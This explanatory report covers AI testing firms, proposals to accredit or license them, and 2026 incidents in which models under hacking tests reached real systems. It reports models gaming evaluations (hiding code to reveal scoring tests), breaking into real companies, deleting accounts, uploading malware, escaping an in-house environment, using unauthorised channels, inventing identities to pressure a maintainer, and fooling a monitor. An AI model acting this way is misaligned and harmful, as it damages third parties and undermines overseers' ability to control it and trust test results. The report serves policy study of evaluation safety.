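# Accreditation, licensing and disclosure duties for AI testing firms

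## What do AI testing firms do, and what would it mean to accredit, license or register them?

AI testing firms are outside organisations that measure what a developer's AI models can do, how those models behave and whether their safeguards hold. Some charge for the work and some do it for free. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic often bring them in during the last days or weeks before a release, and weigh their findings alongside in-house tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

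In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that, NPR reports, includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Nobody has settled who qualifies as one. Earlier that year, several models had reached real computer systems through one testing firm's environment, and no rule written for testing firms governed how the firm built it. Researchers and legislators have proposed registering, certifying, accrediting or licensing testing firms, and these measures differ greatly in what they would stop a firm from doing.

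An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do under stated conditions. The test environment consists of the computers, network connections, tasks and permissions the model works within during the test. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tasks and tools and records the result.

### One test, from contract to report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) published enough about the arrangement for readers to follow it from start to finish.

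METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that such contracts are usually bespoke, that outsiders rarely see the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a later model, Astra. It narrowed its assessment to fit, and then received four days, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Short windows are common. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists eight days for SecureBio with GPT-5.5 and about a week for METR with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

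OpenAI gave METR access to the model through an API, which let METR's software send requests to the model on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI offered the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without some of the released product's safeguards. A firm that tests through an API cannot remove those safeguards itself, so it depends on the developer to serve a version without them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practice of its members, which are large developers, calls for sufficient security guarantees from assessors who receive such versions. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

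METR ran the model through its own harness on METR's own suite of software problems. It also had to watch for cheating, and found more than in any public model it had tested on that harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's result depended on how it treated the model's cheating. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model fell short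 of OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

METR wrote the findings, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post before publication. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about risk, and METR reports that it changed no conclusion because of the review. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on anything else. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

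Other contracts divide the roles differently. A developer may ask an outside firm to rerun the developer's own tests or to design tests for the developer's staff to use. In the second arrangement, one party may build the test environment while another runs a model in it. Publication terms vary too. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control.

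### Four kinds of work that people call auditing

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, complains in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the phrase "AI audit" is so loaded that it is almost impossible to know what people mean by it. This makes it unclear whether a law that regulates "auditors" covers a firm that runs hacking tests.

The METR test was a capability evaluation, which measures how much a model can do. It produces a score or a judgement about whether the model reaches a threshold. The model can pass or fail only if the developer has promised to act on the threshold.

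Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A red team can prove that a fault exists, but its failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is sound, since even expert teams can miss new methods of attack, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes.

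A compliance audit checks an organisation or system against stated criteria and ends in a signed conclusion, but often nobody has written the criteria. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps the client define what "good" means in every engagement. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", which would be closer to a financial audit. Auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, examining the whole company as well as the model.

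Product certification goes further, with a third party stating in writing that a product, such as a toaster or an AI model, meets a standard. A toaster is easier to certify than a model because it will behave next month much as it did in the laboratory. A developer may update a model within weeks, and the same input can produce different outputs on the same day.

Testing firms' work does not always fit these categories. METR also reviews documents, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. That looks like an audit, but METR was judging an argument and had no outside standard to judge it against. METR has been wary of being called an auditor in the past. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI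 as informal pilots, without formal arrangements or commitments on access.

### Who the firms are

CNBC (October 2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, alongside much larger accounting and auditing firms. METR, the best documented, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, up from 20 in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and takes no money from AI companies themselves, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

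Other groups are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Transluce is a research non-profit whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Epoch AI is a non-profit that builds benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). It received $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to its *Support us*.

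The for-profit companies include Irregular, which works on security, and Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries. CNBC reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. In *Investing in Vals*, a16z, one of its investors, pitches the company as an independent scorekeeper and compares its role to that of a credit-rating agency. This is an investor's hope, and not everyone finds credit-rating agencies a reassuring model.

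Accenture is at the other end of the range. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, is to place staff inside Anthropic, at Anthropic's expense. Fathom values the established testing and certification trade, which includes UL, Bureau Veritas and SGS, at more than $400 billion worldwide. UL Solutions already has an employee among the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*. So the same duties might apply to a 30-person start-up and to some of the largest professional firms in the world. They might also apply to universities and government agencies, which can do evaluations too, as Anka Reuel of Stanford pointed out to NPR.

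### What each status would forbid

One way to keep the four legal words apart is to ask what a firm may not do if it lacks the status.

| Status | What the firm has to show | What it may not do without the status |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Its identity and whatever information the law asks for, with no test of competence | Do the covered work without being on the list |
| Certification | That a product, person or management system meets a standard, to a third party's satisfaction | Claim the certificate; it may still do the work |
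| Accreditation | That it is competent at named tasks, to an authoritative body's satisfaction | Call itself accredited for those tasks; it may still do the work |
| Licensing | That it meets the conditions an authority has set | Do the work at all |

Suppose a five-person firm wants to test models' hacking ability. Under compulsory registration, it files a form and can start work immediately. If the only scheme is certification of its information-security management, it can also start immediately, but it cannot show clients a certificate until an outside body has checked its procedures. Accreditation works in much the same way, except that the assessors check whether the firm can run hacking tests. Under licensing, the firm cannot start until it receives permission, which the authority can later withdraw.

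The distinctions between accreditation, licensing and registration become less clear when another law accepts work only from firms with a particular status. EU law, for example, requires outside assessments of certain products and accepts them only from notified bodies, which are assessment organisations designated by a member state. A firm without that designation can still test products, but its assessments do not meet the legal requirement. For a firm that earns most of its income from these required assessments, designation is close to a licence.

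Among current American proposals, Fathom wants governments to license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, CNBC reports. This would be licensing in the strict sense only if unlicensed groups could not go on testing models. If they could, the status would be closer to accreditation with a legal privilege attached. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. The non-profit would be modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States.

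Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would set up accreditation first, because clients cannot tell from outside which firms can do the work.

### What could go wrong, and which status would help

A testing firm can measure incorrectly, write a biased report of correct measurements, or cause harm through the test itself. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

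The GPT-5.6 Sol figures show how unreliable measurement can be even when a firm is careful and candid. Accreditation suits this problem because an assessor can examine how a firm builds and checks its tests. The *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes items an assessor could ask for: evidence that a person or an advanced model can complete at least one sample of the test, a manual check of the logs for technical failures that would make the model look weaker than it is, and small automated tests of any custom scoring software. An accreditor could also draw on the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union.

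Accreditation has two limits. It shows that a firm can carry out a method properly, but researchers still doubt whether the methods predict much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results apply outside the test setting. Also, if SecureBio had been accredited, it would still have had only four days with Astra, though the terms of its accreditation could have forbidden it to draw conclusions from so short a test.

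Biased reports come mostly from testing firms' dependence on the developers they assess. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on those developers. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited Enron's accounts. An accreditor can require impartiality, and a licensing authority can make it a condition of the license. Registration does less, but if the law requires firms to file their sources of income, readers can at least see the conflict of interest. A certificate for good security management would not address this dependence.

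Harm done by the test differs most from the others, because a firm can measure well and report honestly and still leave a gap in its test environment that lets an agent reach a stranger's computers. A firm can also lose confidential information that developers entrust to it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for unreleased models. METR (2026) also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An initial scan of METR's evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

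Of the four, only licensing can stop an unfit firm from running a dangerous test. Accreditation and certification could cover the safety of test environments, but only if the standard includes containment, and a firm that failed the assessment could still run tests. Registration does not prevent dangerous tests, but authorities can use the register to find whom to contact after an accident and to identify the firms covered by a duty to report incidents.

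Accreditation, licensing, registration and disclosure duties don't bind the developer if they apply only to the testing firm, and the developer decides whether the model is tested with its safeguards on.

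## What happened when models reached real systems during outside tests in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of simulated company networks and broke into the systems of real organisations. The simulations came from Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up that Dan Lahav founded in 2023. Irregular sets models to break into these networks so that developers can find out how good a model is at hacking before releasing it. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, the company has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million.

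The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI describe were capture-the-flag exercises. A model receives a made-up scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The models ran without some of the safeguards that stop the public from using them for hacking, because those safeguards would hide what the models can do. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

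### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its in-house tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then began checking its own records for similar incidents on 23 July, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs (each a single attempt by a model at one task) in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs, all in environments that Irregular had built.

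Four of the six runs hit the same company. Irregular had given the exercise's fictional company a name that happened to match an active web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach its simulated target, found the real company online and broke in, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a later and longer Anthropic study, adds that the model downloaded user records in bulk and deleted a user's account. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the target's name and was reachable from the exercise network.

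Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. PyPI's automatic defences removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that routinely scan new uploads. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

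Anthropic's first search of its records was incomplete. To publish quickly, it had relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other targets, gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing allowance.

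Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few developers could afford such a search. A duty to report an incident begins only when a company knows about it.

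### The other three developers

OpenAI, Meta and Google were using the same firm, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate that site. Irregular, whose audit was still under way, had found no effect beyond the site's own data. Meta's account appeared in the press the same week. It had learned of its case from Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays CNBC's reporting. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

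| Developer and model | Event | Discovery | Notice between Irregular and the developer | Notice to affected organisations | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August, by Anthropic | No date given | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | April onwards | 24 July, by Anthropic | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | Began 27 July; two of three reached by 30 July | 30 July |
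| OpenAI: model not named | May, according to Constantin; OpenAI gives no date | By 29 July, apparently by Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta: Muse Spark | May, according to Constantin | By late July, apparently by Irregular | Irregular told Meta in late July | No date given | By 7 August |
| Google: Gemini | May | By late July, apparently by Irregular | Irregular told Google in late July | No date given | 18 September |

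Anthropic ran its tests itself, in environments Irregular had built, so it had the transcripts and found its own incidents. OpenAI says Irregular ran its tests. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection before its July search. If so, the accident at Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with Irregular, led to these discoveries. The connection was already open in January, when the Opus 4.6 model left the environment by the same route that the research model took in a later test.

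No victim is known to have detected the intrusions on its own. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the activity. OpenAI and Irregular both report that the affected parties have been notified, but neither says whether any of them had already detected an intruder. PyPI removed the malicious upload, which protected others from it but did not alert the security company whose database the model had entered.

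The public found out in stages. Irregular later said that it had told the developers concerned in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August a journalist asked the firm whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected, and a spokesperson replied that it could not "go into further details". Google's confirmation came six weeks later.

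### Where the accounts of responsibility differ

Irregular gave its account later in August. *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's engineers chose a company name, but their usual check for existing businesses and websites missed a little-known domain. Because the environment had internet access, the model targeted the real domain in a handful of runs. In one, it strayed to another site with a similar name and picked up credentials that someone had posted publicly. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

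Irregular disabled the scenario and reviewed its logs. It said it was expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup more clearly with customers, recheck invented names before every run, since anyone can register a matching domain, and publish a white paper on safe testing. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, and Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. The Record was less impressed with Irregular's post, which added nothing to earlier disclosures and didn't give the total number of incidents.

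Irregular traces all the incidents to "a single evaluation scenario", but in Anthropic's account the first three each came from a different scenario and the fourth from another challenge in the same environment. The unlucky company name explains the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases, but not the upload to PyPI or the research model's scan of thousands of targets. All of Anthropic's incidents involved the open connection, and Irregular's post gives much less detail about how that came about.

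The developers also describe the connection differently. OpenAI blames a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Meta attributes it to its evaluator, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding with Irregular, and lists precautions that either side could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs in real time. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but argues that realistic tests sometimes need the internet because real attackers use it. None of these statements covers what Irregular and its customers had agreed about internet access, so an outsider cannot tell whether Irregular broke an agreed requirement or nobody had written one down.

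Time pressure may have played a part. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation round, and a job can involve thousands of simulations. Each of Anthropic's incident runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. On that schedule, staff would have little time to read transcripts before results were due.

Accounts differ most on how far the models were at fault. Irregular argues in its post that the real domain was so poorly secured that the incident reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. But Lahav, its chief executive, told a reporter that the firm had made an error and that the models had then compounded it by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also came to put more of the blame on the models. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because Claude had mistaken the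 real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Anthropic reached this view partly by replaying the incidents. It took a transcript, changed one detail just before a harmful step, and let the same model continue from there many times. With nothing changed, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of replays, and in roughly a third of those it went beyond reading pages or data. Adding a record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator cut it to zero. For Mythos 5, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came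 immediately before the step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

These replays started partway through transcripts that were already going wrong, so the percentages may not carry over to a fresh test. They still bear on responsibility, because writing the prompts was Anthropic's job and none of them had stated which systems were in scope. Closing the connection would have prevented all of the harm. A sentence about scope in the prompt might have prevented some of it, though the result for Mythos 5 suggests that the effect would have faded over a run of many hours.

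### Are small vendors the weak point?

The Next Web describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, and Constantin describes them as a matter of supplier management. Both descriptions have considerable merit. Four of the largest AI developers had hired the same small firm, so one badly configured environment exposed outsiders to all four companies' models. But two other accidents that summer make it harder to blame the firm's size or its status as an outside contractor.

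The intrusion at Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI ran in-house. The environment did not provide direct internet access, as OpenAI (2026) explained in July, so the models had to break out. They exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research systems on the way, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also communicated with one another through unauthorised channels. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces some of this to an internal service meant to give agents controlled access to software packages. OpenAI later counted four compromised services, CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports. Hugging Face's security team detected the activity independently and began containing it before OpenAI's disclosure, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent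 AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

OpenAI's environment was more secure than Irregular's and failed against a harder attack, while Irregular's models simply used a connection that had been left open. A checklist would probably have caught Irregular's mistake, since someone only had to try the connection, but it would not necessarily have caught the previously unknown vulnerability in OpenAI's software. OpenAI's test still did serious damage to outsiders, even though the company has far more staff and money than Irregular.

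The second accident happened at UK AISI, a British government institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at its hacking challenges. In ten of them, it counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

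UK AISI had given more guidance than Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute conceded that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, but said the need for them had not been clear in advance, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kumari reports that in later replays, Mythos 5 often continued even after the institute told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, which gives some reason to doubt that instructions would have been enough.

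UK AISI detected its incident much faster than Irregular did. Its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Nobody noticed the January incident in Irregular's environment for seven months. Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, and ordinary security tools flag nearly everything. That is a fair point about reading logs, but it is a weaker defence for a test that is meant to have no internet access, where any connection to an outside address is a sign that something has gone wrong, however innocent it looks.

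Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, whereas UK AISI notified OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting its own incident. UK AISI was more open with the public, publishing the number of runs and of unsanctioned actions within days. Irregular, a firm of 45 people, therefore did worse than the government body on monitoring and public reporting, but better on warning a customer. Size alone does not explain these differences. Anthropic is far larger than Irregular and held the transcripts of its own incidents, but it also failed to notice them until it went looking.

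### How much the record can settle

The strongest evidence against Irregular in particular comes from Anthropic's second search, which covered 481 million transcripts from many environments. All four serious incidents came from environments that Irregular had built. The search may have missed other incidents. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have overlooked the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. Anthropic also has not published how many of its hacking tests ran in Irregular's environments and how many ran elsewhere, so outsiders cannot compare the incident rates.

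It is unclear how many organisations the models attacked. Anthropic's first three incidents affected three different organisations, and Gemini entered three companies' systems, but some of these may be the same. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real domain. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Adding up the developers' announcements could therefore count one victim several times. Irregular counts all the incidents as one issue, which leaves out victims that had no connection to the domain.

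The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The later announcements by OpenAI, Meta and Google are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem, because they concern the same supplier. Little is known about other testing firms, though METR has promised a more detailed update on the initial scan of its own tests.

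Developers' in-house tests are not much better documented. Anthropic has published the size of its searches and what they found. OpenAI's August statement does not give the number of runs that OpenAI or Irregular checked. According to The Next Web, researchers later said that OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. METR is now investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Determining whether outside firms run riskier tests than developers do would require that kind of access at several developers and testing firms, along with the number of tests each had run.

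## Which rules bind AI testing firms today, and why are there so few?

Suppose a 20-person firm in California runs hacking tests for a frontier developer. It builds simulated company networks, runs an unreleased model in them and reports how far the model got. The firm needs no licence for this, and no authority has to inspect its test environments before it starts. Many laws apply to the firm, but legislators wrote almost all of them with other businesses in mind.

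| Duty | Rule written for testing firms | What reaches the firm anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | None | Computer misuse law, which makes it get consent from the owner of any computer it attacks; the developer's decision to supply the model |
| Competence | None for work that a developer commissions; the EU sets criteria for experts whom the European Commission appoints | The EU Code of Practice, through the developer's choice of evaluator; negligence law, which expects reasonable care |
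| Security | None | The developer's contract; data protection law, if the firm handles personal data |
| Insurance | None for harm done by a test | Workers' compensation cover, which California requires of employers; whatever cover the client demands |
| Incident reporting | None for a model that enters a stranger's computer | Data breach laws in some cases; any promise to notify the client |
| Publication | None | Confidentiality terms, which usually restrict publication |

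Three state laws from 2026 deal with AI auditors: California's SB 813 and AB 1405, and Illinois's SB 315. The table leaves them out because a firm that only runs hacking tests may not count as an auditor under these laws.

A testing firm outside the United States may also depend on American permission for access to a model. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to seek licences to supply its two most capable models to foreigners, according to a press release from the University of Surrey. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it disabled the models. The press release does not discuss testing firms, but the rule covered "any foreign person", which seems to include a tester in London or Tel Aviv. The rule restricted access without regard to a tester's competence or care.

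### Frontier AI laws bind the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which has to cover their use of third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no qualifications for evaluators and no minimum amount of outside testing. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, but not a testing firm's staff.

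Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The accidents in Irregular's environments would probably not have qualified. The definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Breaking into a small company's database and taking its user records would not alone meet any of these conditions.

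New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, resembles SB 53 in most respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It too regulates the company that builds the model, so it would give the California firm no more duties than SB 53 does.

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act itself lets developers do the required evaluations in-house.

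The expectation of outside testing comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which offers developers one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices. Developers that sign the Code must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. The developer must give them adequate access, which may include the model's internal workings, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

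A developer may do without outside evaluators if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if the developer has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days.

The second exemption depends largely on the word "qualified". Since no authority keeps a list of qualified evaluators, a developer that doesn't want to be tested could set very strict criteria and report that nobody met them. A developer with good intentions has to judge evaluators' competence in fields where it may have hired them because it lacks experts of its own. Accreditation would help with both problems, but only if enough firms obtained it.

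The Code's chairs call it a voluntary tool for developers, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and testing firms do not sign it. If an evaluator ignores its security protocols, the evaluator answers only to the developer, which has to answer to the Commission.

### When the Commission chooses the evaluator

*Article 92* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, allows the EU to test a model without waiting for the developer to hire anyone. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API or other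 technical means, including source code. The request must give the Commission's reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal.

These experts have to meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel. They need particular expertise in AI, must be independent of any AI provider and must be able to work diligently and objectively. The Commission's rules for the panel itself are stricter about financial ties. Members may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports. The Commission appointed 60 people to the panel in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

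Article 92 comes closer than the American frontier laws to a rule about who may evaluate a model, but it applies only to evaluations on the Commission's behalf. A firm that depends on developers' fees would struggle to show that it is independent of every provider, so the Commission may find it hardest to appoint the people with the most recent practice at testing frontier models.

A more detailed regulation on these evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026. It covers the technical means of access, expert selection and the protection of confidential information, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. None of this changes the California firm's position when a developer hires it privately.

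### The general law that does reach the firm

Under computer misuse law, a hacking test that leaves its environment looks much like a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly applies only if the person intended to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. A developer can authorise a testing firm to attack the developer's own systems, but not those of a stranger whose domain name matches a fictional target in the test.

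Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. A court cannot convict a model, so they would have to attribute the intrusion to a person who intended it. Irregular's staff meant the models to attack simulated machines, and an engineer who left a connection open by mistake did not intend an intrusion. The case would be stronger if staff had watched a model enter a real company's system and let it carry on. Who the defendant is might also depend on who was running the model. Anthropic ran its own tests in Irregular's environments, whereas OpenAI says Irregular ran the tests of its model.

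Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind prosecutors in other countries or stop victims from suing. Victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the statute bars claims over negligently designed software. A firm might argue that this bar covers a badly built test environment.

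Negligence law fits an accident better because it does not require intent. The victim would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable tester would do, and caused harm that the law compensates. The first accidents may have been hard to foresee, but a firm that leaves a connection open now cannot easily claim that the result was unforeseeable. The standard of care is less clear, because courts often look at what others in a trade do, and AI testing firms have few agreed practices for containing models.

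Victims also have difficulty getting compensation. In California, as in many other places, courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship. A company that spends a week investigating an intruder and resetting passwords has mainly lost money. A victim also has to know whom to sue, and if it never noticed the intrusion, it depends on the possible defendants to tell it what happened.

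Contract law gives the developer and the testing firm rights against each other. Their contract can cover almost anything, from internet access to who pays for an accident. An affected third party usually cannot enforce a contract it did not sign. The developer and the firm also cannot sign away a third party's claims, so a clause that releases the firm from liability protects the firm only from claims by the developer.

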